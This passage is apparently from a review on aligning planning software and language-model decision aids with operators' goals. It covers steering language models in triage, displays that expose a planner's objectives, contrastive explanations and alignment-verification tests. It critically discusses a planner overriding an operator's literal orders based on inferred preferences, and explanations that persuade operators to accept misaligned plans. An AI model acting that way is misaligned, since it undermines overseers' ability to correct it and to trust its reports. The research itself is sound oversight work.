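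A comparison of this kind can miss disagreements about individual patients. If two decision-makers each favour saving the most lives in half of the cases, their divergence is zero, even if they never do so in the same case. The profiles were also rough. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but an early trial used about 12 per attribute and the next used six.

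### Steering a language model

Several teams use language models to make the triage decisions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions that define an attribute, such as fairness, and describe how a person with a high or low level of it decides. They asked the model the same question five times with the "high" instructions and five times with the "low" ones. If the target was high fairness, they added a point to an option each time the model chose it under "high" and subtracted a point each time the model chose it under "low", so an option chosen four times under "high" and once under "low" would score 3.

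On 62 triage scenarios, the best of the small models tested made the intended choice about 50% of the time without instructions, 78% with instructions, and 85% with both instructions and voting. These models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same scenarios, using instructions but no voting. The newer models made the intended choice 66% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% without instructions.

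Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, corrected errors in the scenarios and expanded the set to 200. They found that models followed "high" targets much more readily than "low" ones. GPT-4o, for example, made the intended choice in 88% of cases when the target was high and in 22% when it was low. Their method, which has the model list the relevant factors, score them and add up the scores, much as an objective function does, raised the figure for low targets to 68%. An average over both kinds of target would hide the weaker performance on low targets from an operator who wants the software to take more risks or make more exceptions to the rules than it does by default.

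Kitware, one of the companies that built the software, describes a later design in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the software then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's profile. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper behind the design, the software can compute the ratings once and reuse them for any profile. It could therefore switch to a different medic's profile without running the model again, which is useful when time is short.

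Choosing the option closest to a person's profile is different from maximising a score. If a medic's profile is 0.7 for saving the most lives, an option rated 0.72 beats one rated 0.95 because it is closer to 0.7. This makes sense for reproducing how someone decides, but it would be a poor way to plan searches, since an operator who cares moderately about coverage would still take more of it if nothing else got worse.

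Inferring an operator's priorities may not require a language model. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, compared GPT-5 and GPT-4 with an older method that looks up similar past decisions. All three matched the target profiles about equally well, and the older method did slightly better for a moderate attitude to risk. But the profiles belonged to three invented people, so the test could not measure how well any method would match a real person.

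### Whether people trust software that decides as they do

The early evidence from In the Moment was weak. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between how well the software matched people and how much they trusted it. When they tried again with revised scenarios, a closer match on the preference for saving the most lives predicted trust, but a closer match on the preference about patients' recovery did not. After they rescored the same data with a new way of measuring these preferences, the link held for both. The new method may well be better, but the link for recovery appeared only after rescoring, so it needs confirmation with new participants.

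Later results are more encouraging. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff and four attributes, two of which were how far people favour patients from their own unit and patients who were not to blame for the situation. Participants saw decisions by closely matched, unmatched and deliberately mismatched software, and rated their trust in each. A closer match went with higher trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in the ratings.

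Participants who had to choose between matched software and the standard version picked the matched one 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The preference for matched software is compatible with the weak correlation, because a trust rating also reflects how trusting a person is in general, while a direct choice between two versions cancels that out. But the 85% does not show how many participants would still have handed over the decision if they could have kept it.

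People without medical training respond similarly. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 civilians to make triage decisions and then judge an AI's. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant.

British and American researchers ran a further trial with military medics in October 2025, first on desktop computers and then in virtual reality. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes the trial's design but gives no results. The programme has since expanded into cybersecurity.

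These studies measure trust and willingness to delegate, not whether the trust is well calibrated or whether patients would do better. The researchers also treat the attributes as stable traits. That assumption is reasonable for a medic's attitude to saving lives, but it would not work for an operator whose priorities change with each new order.

### Same choices, different goals

Any method that infers goals from choices is limited because several goals can explain the same choices. In the building search, when the chance of a threat is 0.3, every operator with a health weight below 0.77 should go in unprotected. A planner could observe a hundred such choices and still be unable to distinguish a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.7. The difference would show only at a more dangerous site, where a mistake does the most harm. Designers can avoid this problem by asking the operator deliberately chosen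 test questions before the mission.

The operator may also not be using weights at all. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that many methods assume, without checking, that people maximise a weighted sum. They cite earlier interviews in which many people described rules with thresholds instead.

Suppose an operator follows the rule "use the armoured robot whenever the threat is above 40%". With the penalties used in the simulation, this operator makes exactly the same choices as one with a health weight of 0.71, so a planner that estimates this weight predicts every choice correctly. Then the armoured robot develops a fault and takes four times as long to arrive. At a weight of 0.71, the delay now outweighs the injury even if a gunman is certain to be inside, so the planner stops proposing the armoured robot altogether. The operator still wants it at every site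 where the threat is above 40%. The planner's earlier predictions did not reveal this disagreement because the rule and the weight had always led to the same choices.

### Rushed and mistaken choices

Rushed choices are poor evidence about goals. An operator with ten seconds left may approve a plan because there is no time to change it, or keep the old one because comparing the two would take too long. Suppose haste reduces the difference between the profiles, so that a "speed first" operator declines protection with probability 0.55 and a "safety first" operator with probability 0.45. After the operator declines protection three times, the planner should assign "speed first" a probability of 65%. If it still uses the probabilities for calm choices, it will assign 95%.

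A planner could make its updates smaller when the operator is busy, for example by lowering κ. It would need a measure of workload, such as the number of unanswered messages, and a reasonable estimate of how much haste affects choices. Bhat and colleagues cite simulations by Milli and colleagues in which a robot did better by acting on its estimate of an imperfectly rational person's preferences than by obeying each order literally. These results support giving less weight to any single hasty choice, but using them to justify overriding an operator is risky, because an order that departs from past behaviour may be a slip or the first sign that the mission has changed.

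An operator's factual mistakes are harder to handle because the planner can misread them as goals. Suppose an operator has a health weight of 0.8 and believes the chance of a threat at a site is 0.2. Given that belief, going in unprotected is the right choice. If the planner has better information and puts the chance at 0.6, it will conclude from this choice that the operator's health weight must be below 0.63. At the next site with a threat chance of 0.6, it may advise going in unprotected, although the operator would want protection if they knew the true risk.

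In the simulated disaster, the coordinator sent players towards the radioactive cloud. A planner learning from his choices could have wrongly inferred that he cared little about the players' safety. To avoid this error, the planner would have to estimate what the operator believed as well as what they wanted, and a single choice is rarely enough to determine both.

A planner should not copy every choice that reflects the operator's values. In one scenario from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief is more seriously injured. The unsteered model treats the thief first, but when instructed to reward moral merit, it treats the other person first. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating some of the wounded before others. Software that closely matched a medic who favoured the deserving, or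 members of their own unit, would repeat that preference with every patient, and the medic might trust it more as a result.

Closer alignment is not always worth having. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues formally that, for particular kinds of problem, a person can gain by delegating to a system with noticeably different values if it assesses the facts more accurately or has better options. A planner that puts slightly too much weight on saving fuel but predicts target movements well might find more of the operator's targets than one with perfect weights and poor predictions.

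Designers can also restrict what the planner learns. It could infer from an operator's edits how much searching matters relative to tracking, while the ban on strikes stays a hard limit that only a new order can lift. Otherwise, three strikes approved by mistake, like those in the experiment by Clare and colleagues, would count as evidence that the operator wanted more strikes.

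## Showing the operator what the planner is optimising

An operator can correct a planner's priorities only after noticing that they are wrong, whether the designers wrote them or the planner inferred them from past choices. Linegang and colleagues argued that the usual way of designing displays makes goal conflicts harder to see. Designers ask experts what they need to know and build the screen around the answers. The experts mention information relevant to their stated goals, and perhaps to some unstated ones, but they have little reason to ask about goals that only the designers built into the planner. The resulting display might show the enemy's ships in detail but omit the fuel margins that determine where the planner sends the aircraft.

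### Mapping secrecy and danger separately

Linegang and colleagues proposed an ecological display instead. It starts from everything that can affect the mission, whether or not operators usually pay attention to it. Their prototype map has a blue line where the enemy could detect a vehicle and a red line where a vehicle could be harmed. The blue line combines the reach of enemy sensors with light, weather and physical barriers. The red line combines enemy weapons with bad weather and the distance each vehicle can still travel.

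The operator can break a line down into its parts. Suppose a route swings wide around a stretch of open water, which looks like a mistake on an ordinary map. The operator opens the red line and finds that a fuel margin accounts for the detour. The planner is keeping fuel in reserve, and the operator can judge whether that reserve matters on this mission. If the cause were a missile battery, the operator would probably want the detour too.

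The evidence for this design comes from expert feedback, not a controlled trial. Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive. Those who knew it less well also objected to the underlying idea of grouping information that is traditionally kept in separate categories.

The map also leaves out how much weight the planner gives to staying behind the blue line. One planner might treat the line as a hard limit and another might apply only a small penalty for crossing it, but the map would look the same for both until they proposed different routes.

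### Comparing the current plan with the proposed one

A display can give the operator a better idea of the objective function by showing who gains and who loses from a new plan. Ryan and colleagues did this for their aircraft-carrier planner. Each aircraft has a timeline, with its current schedule in the upper half and the proposed one in the lower. A separate diamond has a quarter for each of the four groups the operator ranks. A small green triangle in a quarter means the group would do better under the new schedule, and a large red one means it would do worse.

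If several returning aircraft are short of fuel and the diamond shows a large red triangle for aircraft in the air, the operator can see the conflict before reading any timelines. Navy personnel had seen the system several times, but Ryan and colleagues had not run a full usability study, so they had no figures for how quickly or accurately people read the diamond.

This sort of comparison does not reveal a fault that both plans share. Suppose a team is flying a plan that tracks 30% of the known targets, and the planner proposes another that also tracks 30%. The display would show no change in tracking and would not indicate that a third plan could track 80%.

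In OPS-USERS, the operator can explore alternatives to the two plans by dragging a missing task into the working copy to see the effect of adding it. This works well for one task. But if the planner gives tracking too little weight, it may leave out six targets, which the operator has to drag in one at a time. At ten seconds each, that takes a minute, and the next replanning can drop them again because the objective function hasn't changed. A higher weight on tracking could bring back all six at once, but the operator first has to realise that the six omissions have one cause.

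### Why not track target 3?

When a task drops out of the working copy, the operator has to guess why. A contrastive explanation, which answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", could supply the reason. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to produce one. If the operator asks "why not track target 3?", the software adds a constraint to the planning problem requiring some vehicle to track target 3. The planner solves the new problem, and the software displays the original and new plans with the differences marked.

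In an invented case, the planner gives searching a weight of 1.0 and tracking 0.5, while the operator's latest orders imply the reverse:

| | Area searched | Targets tracked | Planner's score | Operator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 80% | 50% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Plan that includes target 3 | 70% | 65% | 1.025 | 1.00 |

Tracking target 3 would reduce the area searched by ten percentage points and increase tracking by 15 points. An operator whose orders put tracking first would accept that trade, which shows that the planner's weights still favour searching. If no vehicle had enough fuel to reach target 3, the planner would have found no plan that includes it, and changing the weights would not have helped.

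People seem to ask contrastive questions naturally. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three different problems and collected 168 questions, about 90% of which were contrastive questions about particular decisions. In 75 of them, people asked why the plan included a certain action at all, and in only 17 why it left one out. This is a worry for misaligned plans because people seem to question what they can see, so they may not ask about a target the plan neglects.

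The extra computing is usually quick. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions from 12 planning problems, and the median extra planning time for each problem was below 4 seconds. But one question added almost two minutes, and 86 got no answer within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Some of the new plans were better than the originals by the planner's own measure, because the planner had not found the best plan the first time. A "why not?" question can therefore reveal that the search stopped too early, as well as that a weight is wrong. Because the planner may also miss the best plan that meets the operator's demand, its answer can overstate how much the demand would worsen the plan.

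In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand a plan for a warehouse. Ten saw two plans with the differences highlighted, and the other ten saw the same plans side by side without highlighting. The first group was more satisfied with the explanations: its median answer was "somewhat agree", while the other group's was neutral. Their satisfaction does not show whether they would have spotted a bad plan. The volunteers also had no deadline, and both groups spent roughly five minutes per question asked.

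Asking about one demand at a time can take many rounds. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning tool that lets the user propose several actions together. The tool identifies which actions are compatible, prompts the user to choose when some conflict, and builds a plan around the choice.

*Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier system, RADAR, which reversed the roles, with fire commanders writing the plan and the software checking it. RADAR calculates conditions that every successful plan must meet, such as having fire engines available, and warns the commander if one cannot be met. All seven people surveyed said the alerts made them more aware of the situation. The commander's own priorities shape the plan from the start, which removes one source of misalignment. However, the alerts address whether the plan can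 work, not what it is meant to achieve, and the commander has to spend time writing it.

### Goals that cannot be met together

A contrastive answer compares two plans. Plan-property analysis covers every possible plan at once, by finding the smallest sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together. Suppose an operator wants to search the southeast, track target 3, keep a vehicle beside a damaged boat, and save enough fuel for a second mission. The software might find two conflicts:

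conflict 1: search the southeast + track target 3 + stay beside the boat

conflict 2: track target 3 + save fuel

The vehicles can achieve any two of the goals in the first conflict, but not all three. If the current plan leaves out target 3, the operator can ask why and learn that tracking it would mean giving up the fuel reserve and either the search or the boat. The operator can then decide whether target 3 is worth those losses.

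*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool built around this method for people whose preferences are hard to put into a formula. The conflicts it shows between goals depend on what the vehicles can do and not on any weights, so a wrong weight in the objective function cannot distort them, but a missing goal can. If nobody has listed secrecy as a goal, it will not appear in any conflict, and the operator may conclude that a plan has no drawbacks when it reveals the mission.

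In a pilot study with six planning researchers, the three who could ask questions all reached 9 out of 14 points, after an average of about six rounds of planning. Of the three who could not ask questions, two averaged 8.5 points after ten rounds and one gave up early.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, ran a much larger test, with 100 people on each of three problems. Participants scored points for each goal their plan met and earned a bonus for a high total, and half of them could ask why a plan did not meet a goal. On a problem about a parent's busy afternoon, the group with explanations did significantly better throughout the 30 minutes. On package deliveries, its lead became significant only after 15 minutes, and on a Mars rover problem its lead was never significant. The comparison is slightly biased in favour of explanations, because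 the researchers excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and those who remained may have been more diligent than the group without explanations.

Long lists of conflicts are hard to use, and a language model might help by picking out what matters. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a parent's afternoon whose 19 goals produced 224 minimal conflicts. One group chose from fixed questions and got templated answers. The other could write questions in ordinary language. A language model translated these questions, conventional software looked up the conflicts, and the language model phrased the answer.

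| | Fixed questions | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 13.8% | 15.2% |
| Average time spent, in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Participants with the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but they did not score significantly higher, so the language model did not measurably help them get the plan they wanted. The software had no information about how many points each goal was worth, which put participants in much the same position as an operator whose priorities the planner lacks. Within the language-model group, participants who asked more questions scored higher, though more motivated people might have done both.

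Fouilhé and colleagues also checked 100 of the questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors led only to another round of clarification. That delay matters little in a 15-minute exercise, but much more when an operator has half a minute to decide.

### Correcting the operator's picture

Sometimes a sound plan looks wrong because the operator is missing a fact. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a change to the person's picture of the situation that makes the planner's plan the best one available. To keep the message short, the software looks for the smallest set of corrections after which

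cost of the planner's plan = lowest cost of any plan

with both costs calculated from the corrected picture. For example, a robot in a damaged building takes a 90-metre corridor, although the commander's map shows a 50-metre route. Rubble has blocked three passages since someone drew the map, one on the short route and two elsewhere. If the 90-metre corridor becomes the shortest route on the map once the commander marks the first blockage, the software does not need to mention the other two.

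To study how people give such explanations, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 students to play the robot and each justify 12 routes by correcting a teammate's faulty map. Students who only had to show that the route was correct and optimal mostly described every difference between the maps. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest sufficient correction. The students generally thought that map corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were enough, and many added notes in their own words.

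That experiment examined how people write explanations and did not test whether the explanations help anyone catch a mistake. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) views the wider evidence favourably, citing studies with maps in which people understood explanations of this kind and considered them necessary.

However, these corrections leave the plan unchanged and revise the operator's mental model until the plan looks right. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation partly as an update to the person's mental model that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal in that model too. This works when the operator doesn't know that a corridor is blocked, but if the planner has the wrong goal, the same procedure can lead the operator to accept a bad plan.

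In the harbour example, the operator expects a detour around the coastal radar, but the planner proposes the short route. Suppose a headwind has made the detour use 40% more fuel, and the operator doesn't know this. The software reports the headwind, which is true and relevant, and the short route starts to look reasonable. But the operator never told the planner about the need for secrecy, so the software's estimate of the operator's model doesn't include it. The software stops looking for corrections once fuel use justifies the short route. As *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes, the original method assumes that the software already knows the user's model, and an implicit goal breaks that assumption.

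Any fluent account of a plan's advantages may make people more willing to approve it, whether or not it serves the right goal. Contrastive questions carry less of this risk, because the operator's demand changes the planning problem rather than the operator's understanding of it. Krarup and colleagues accept that someone may finish the process convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner can offer. Other algorithms search for the goal the operator intended.

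The cost of this depends on how often the goal is wrong. Suppose again that accepting a misaligned plan costs 0.40 and changing a sound one costs 0.10. Suppose also that explanations raise acceptance of sound plans from 80% to 95%, and of misaligned plans from 40% to 60%. If a share p of the plans is misaligned, the change in the average loss is

(0.20 × 0.40)p − (0.15 × 0.10)(1 − p) = 0.095p − 0.015

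With these numbers, explanations reduce the loss when fewer than about 16% of plans are misaligned and increase it when more are. A new order can immediately push the share of misaligned plans past 16%. In a study that measured only how many people accepted the planner's proposals, both increases in acceptance would look like a success.

### Reading an explanation in seconds

Participants in these studies had many minutes to explore a plan. An OPS-USERS operator who gets a new plan every 45 seconds can spare only about 11 seconds to review each one. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, which leaves about one second to review the plan itself.

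Asking questions takes longer still. In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, participants averaged one question every 37 seconds with the fixed list and one every 73 seconds with the language model, including the time they spent choosing goals. In the larger test by Eifler and colleagues, explanations gave participants no significant advantage after nine minutes on two of the three problems. These people were new to the tasks, and trained operators would be faster. On the rover problem, participants who had used the tool before often did significantly better than newcomers with the same explanations.

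Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment is more direct evidence. The time limit made people with written explanations worse at judging the AI's advice. A hurried reader may read the conclusion without checking the reasons, or may have too little time left to judge the case independently. Neither possibility supports showing a paragraph of text to someone who has to approve a plan immediately.

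People who oversee language-model agents have even more to read, since one request can lead several agents to take many steps each. *OrchVis* proposes software that splits a request into goals, lets the user edit them before work starts, and then displays progress on each one. The steps stay hidden unless the user opens them. When two goals conflict, as when an outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the software flags the conflict and suggests repairs. This should take much less reading than a log of everything the agents did, but the 2025 paper left user studies for future work.

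Hiding the steps has a risk. *OrchVis* cites earlier research in which people looked at outcomes first and examined the process only if the result seemed wrong. The software judges progress by its own reading of the request, so if the user overlooks a misreading at the start, every goal can appear complete although the agents did the wrong thing. The paper's measure of progress also needs care:

score = share of hard conditions met + λ × share of soft conditions met

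Here λ sets how much the soft (optional) conditions count. If λ is 0.5, a result that breaks one of ten hard conditions but meets all the soft ones scores 1.40, while a result that meets all the hard conditions and half of the soft ones scores only 1.25. The software also reports whether each goal has been achieved, and a user in a hurry would do better to look at that than at the score.

For decisions that take seconds, a simple visual signal like the carrier planner's diamond is probably more useful than a written explanation. Designers could also display the planner's current top priority and the time someone last changed it, next to the time of the latest order. If the priority was last changed at 14:02 and the order came at 14:10, the operator has a reason to check the weights before approving a plan. Longer explanations fit better into training or quiet parts of the mission, when an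 operator can ask "why not?" about a dozen typical plans and learn what the planner tends to give up.

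## Questions and tests that detect a mismatched goal

Even with a good display, the operator still has to notice when the planner is pursuing the wrong goal. Software can help by prompting the operator for goals they may have left out or by checking whether the planner ranks plans as the operator would.

### A request that allows the wrong plan

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard, so the robot uses those, although the person wanted good tea. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, use this example to define goal misalignment in the terms of automated planning, where a goal is a set of facts that must be true when the plan ends. A stated goal is misaligned with the intended goal if

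some plan the robot could carry out achieves every fact in the stated goal but not every fact in the intended goal

The goal "the tea is ready" is misaligned because the robot could satisfy it by making tea from the poor leaves. It would be aligned in a kitchen with only good leaves.

This definition is stricter than one that counts a difference in goals only if it changes the best plan. If the good leaves were nearest, the robot would use them without loss, but the request would still be misaligned as long as poor leaves were within reach. The definition therefore identifies requests that could go wrong, whether or not they have. That suits replanning, because the best plan can change within seconds while the request stays the same.

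Mechergui and Sreedharan trace the problem to the person's mistaken belief about what the robot can do. The person didn't mention quality because they imagined the robot climbing a ladder to fetch the good leaves, but this robot cannot climb. Asking "Is that all you want?" would not help, because people don't mention things they assume will happen anyway. They don't specify that tea should contain water, for example, but they can say whether they would mind tea without it if asked directly.

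### Working back from the plan the operator had in mind

The algorithm in *Goal Alignment* needs the plan the operator had in mind. It simulates that plan using the operator's beliefs about the planner and lists the facts that would be true at the end. This list must include the intended goal, along with side effects the operator doesn't care about. In the tea example, the list would include that the leaves are good and that the robot used the ladder.

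If the planner can achieve everything on the list, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, starting with those whose answers are likely to settle the most. Part of this ranking is an estimate of how likely the operator is to want each fact, based on how well the fact explains the length of the operator's plan:

probability that the operator wants fact f ∝ e^(−β × |length of the operator's plan − length of the shortest plan for the stated goal plus f|)

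The algorithm calculates both lengths using the operator's beliefs. A higher β makes unexplained steps count more, and the tests used a β of 1. The ladder plan has five steps: fetch the ladder, place it, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. Making tea from the poor leaves takes two steps. Wanting good leaves explains all five steps of the ladder plan, so that fact gets a relative weight of 1. Wanting a warm kettle leaves three steps unexplained, because the two-step plan also warms the kettle, so that fact gets a weight of e^−3, or about 0.05.

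The questions stop when a single plan achieves the stated goal, every fact the operator has confirmed, and every fact still on the list. They also stop if the operator confirms something the planner cannot achieve, because no plan can then do what the operator meant.

In the harbour example, the operator asked for pictures but did not mention secrecy. Suppose the operator imagined a detour around the radar with a refuelling stop on an island, but the island's airstrip has closed. The planner cannot include the stop, so it asks whether the stop matters. If the operator says no, the planner looks for a route that gets the pictures without alerting the enemy, because secrecy is still on the list. This works only if the planner can represent whether the enemy is alerted.

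Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. For each one, they removed a randomly chosen fact from the stated goal and randomly altered the simulated operator's beliefs about what actions require and do. They ran each problem ten times.

| Type of problem | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the rest | Possible questions in the rest | Average seconds in the rest |
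|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0 of 5 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 3 to 6 |
| Deliveries by drivers and trucks | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 | 20 |
| Lifts | 3 of 5 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 11 to 13 |
| Parcel logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.3 | 12 | 9 |
| Planetary rovers | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 | 35 |

Thirteen problems needed no questions, and the planner solved them in 0.7 to 4.7 seconds. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider all of these times short enough for real-time interaction. But the other 12 problems needed about ten questions on average, which software answered instantly. A person taking five seconds per question would need about 50 seconds on average, and nearly two and a half minutes for the hardest rover problem.

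The missing goals were also chosen at random, whereas real operators leave out what they take for granted, so the test may be easier or harder than practice. A larger problem is that the algorithm needs a complete description of what the operator believes about the planner. Model reconciliation, which corrects the operator's beliefs until the plan makes sense, has the same requirement. *Goal Alignment* instead uses the mismatch between the operator's beliefs and the planner to correct the planner's goal.

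Achieving everything on the list can waste effort. If the operator's plan happens to leave a boat at the northern buoy, the planner may send one there without asking, even though the operator doesn't need it there. The method also treats each fact as either wanted or not, so it can find a missing goal but can't detect when a goal has been given the wrong weight.

### Expectations instead of a true objective

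Mechergui and Sreedharan's later paper, *Expectation Alignment* (2024), starts from an objective function supplied by the operator and does not also need a plan. It describes a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches writes an objective that rewards pressing the wrong one. If somebody corrects the objective, the machine ends up safe, but the supervisor will think the correction is a mistake.

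They use this example to prove that there may be no objective function that produces the expected result both in the operator's picture and in reality. A planner that searches for the operator's "true" weights may therefore be looking for something that does not exist. The expectation behind the objective, here that the machine ends up safe, applies in both. They call an objective misspecified if the operator would accept it but at least one plan that is optimal under it in the planner's model violates an expectation.

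With the OPS-USERS planner, for example, vehicles stopped actively tracking known targets when an operator chose area coverage as the only priority. An operator might choose that setting believing that the vehicles would keep tracking while they searched. Estimating this operator's weights from the setting would give tracking almost no value, even though the operator was counting on it.

To find such expectations, the algorithm works out which plans would be optimal if the operator's understanding of the situation were correct. The operator may want the planner to visit any place that all of these plans visit, and to avoid any place that none of them visit. The algorithm then looks for a real plan that fits all these possible expectations. If there isn't one, it asks about the expectations that prevent one, using questions such as "do I need to visit this?" or "do I need to avoid this?"

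The algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions in tests on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes. Its computing time ranged from 3 seconds on a small grid to 225 seconds on one with 144 squares. An adapted version of an older method, which asks no questions, finished in under a second, but its plans violated about one to six expectations on average. Another method that does ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Software again simulated the operator, and the algorithm had full access to the simulated beliefs.

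*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxed that last requirement, so the planner needs only a set of beliefs the user might hold. In the paper's example, a tourist who doesn't know there is a metro asks for a route to a museum, expecting to cross the river and see the city centre on the way. The tourist doesn't mention these sights because every route they can imagine passes them. The algorithm looks for such unavoidable points in each version of the city the tourist might have in mind, and asks about the ones it cannot fit into a real route.

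Tulli and colleagues needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average with 20 possible pictures and the smallest grids, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when they asked about every candidate. On grids of 64 squares, the reduction was larger in three of the four environments, with 3.2 questions instead of 11.6, but preparing the questions took more than five minutes. They left studies with real users for future work.

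### Testing weights by comparing plans

Comparing plans can show whether a planner gives coverage too much weight relative to tracking, which questions about facts cannot. Plan A from the earlier example scores 0.9 on coverage and 0.3 on tracking, and plan B scores 0.5 and 0.9. An operator who prefers A must have a coverage weight above 0.6. If the planner ranks B higher, its coverage weight is below 0.6, so its goal differs from the operator's.

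More questions narrow the range. In general, a preference for plan X over plan Y means that

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) > 0

where the x's and y's are the plans' scores on coverage and tracking. Suppose the operator also prefers A to a plan F, which scores 0.95 and 0.1. This puts the coverage weight below 0.8. A planner that gives the same two answers has a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, and it will choose A whenever these three plans are the options, as the operator would. Comparing A with a plan that scores 0.7 and 0.6 would add nothing, because the threshold for that pair is 0.6 again.

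Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turned this idea into what they call a "driver's test" for robots. A robot's answers are correct if they match the person's preferences. The method first lists the conditions a robot's weights must meet for it to choose only actions that are best by the person's weights. It then checks each condition in turn. If the others already imply it, the question that tests it is redundant.

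In one example, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal without going into the water. Two questions are enough to test it. The first checks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander about on land, and the second whether it would rather walk on land than through water. Any robot that answers both correctly will choose an optimal path from every square, provided it meets the assumptions of the proof.

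The result guarantees a limit on loss, measured by the person's own weights. Under exact alignment, the robot's choices cause no loss in any situation, while a looser version allows a loss of up to ε in each. Brown and colleagues proved that an idealised tester, who can build environments and inspect the robot's entire behaviour in them, needs only two environments to verify alignment in infinitely many others that share the same goal.

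The proof that a short list of comparisons can detect a mismatched goal assumes that the robot always makes the best choice by its own weights. A fast planner often doesn't, so it could pass the test and still propose a poor plan because it stopped searching too early. The proof also requires the robot and the person to score plans on the same quantities. A planner with no term for secrecy could answer every question about coverage and tracking correctly and still choose a route past the radar.

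The exact test requires the person's weights, which operators seldom know. Brown and colleagues therefore also built tests from people's preferences, using a driving simulator. With simulated people, the best tests classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions used to learn the preferences. Asking the simulated people more than 50 questions improved accuracy very little.

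With real preferences, accuracy fell to 72% at best, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers used their own preferences and decided which robots were truly aligned by checking whether one path from each looked reasonable. They acknowledged that this procedure was not justified. The result suggests that the method can work with human answers, but it doesn't give operators a usable error rate.

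If the tester can observe only what a robot does, and cannot ask it to compare plans, exact verification is impossible. This matters when a supplier does not reveal how its planner scores plans. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that tests of language models provide no information about behaviour outside the situations they cover.

### From pass or fail to a score

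A pass-or-fail test gives a designer little help in adjusting the weights. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a graded measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some plans, the objective function ranks the same plans, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

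The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four plans make six pairs, so if the rankings disagree on one pair, the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

In one simple simulated task, scores based on 12 ranked examples closely tracked scores based on 1,200, so a person may not need to rank many plans. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience tried to choose the better of two objective functions on behalf of an expert. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% when they also saw the scores. The expert's ranking was generated from the task's true measure of success, so it contained no human inconsistency.

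The coefficient can be the same whether or not a disagreement causes a loss. If the operator's and planner's rankings of four plans differ only in the order of the best two, the coefficient is 0.67 and the planner chooses the wrong plan. If they differ only in the order of the worst two, it is also 0.67, but there is no loss while the best plan is available. The coefficient is more useful for checking a planner before a mission when it is reported with the loss on each test case.

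A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested the coefficient on a harder task, setting eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six practitioners who saw the coefficient produced objective functions that got the lander to its pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for five practitioners who did not see it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and results varied widely within them. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so this is work for designers to do before a mission.

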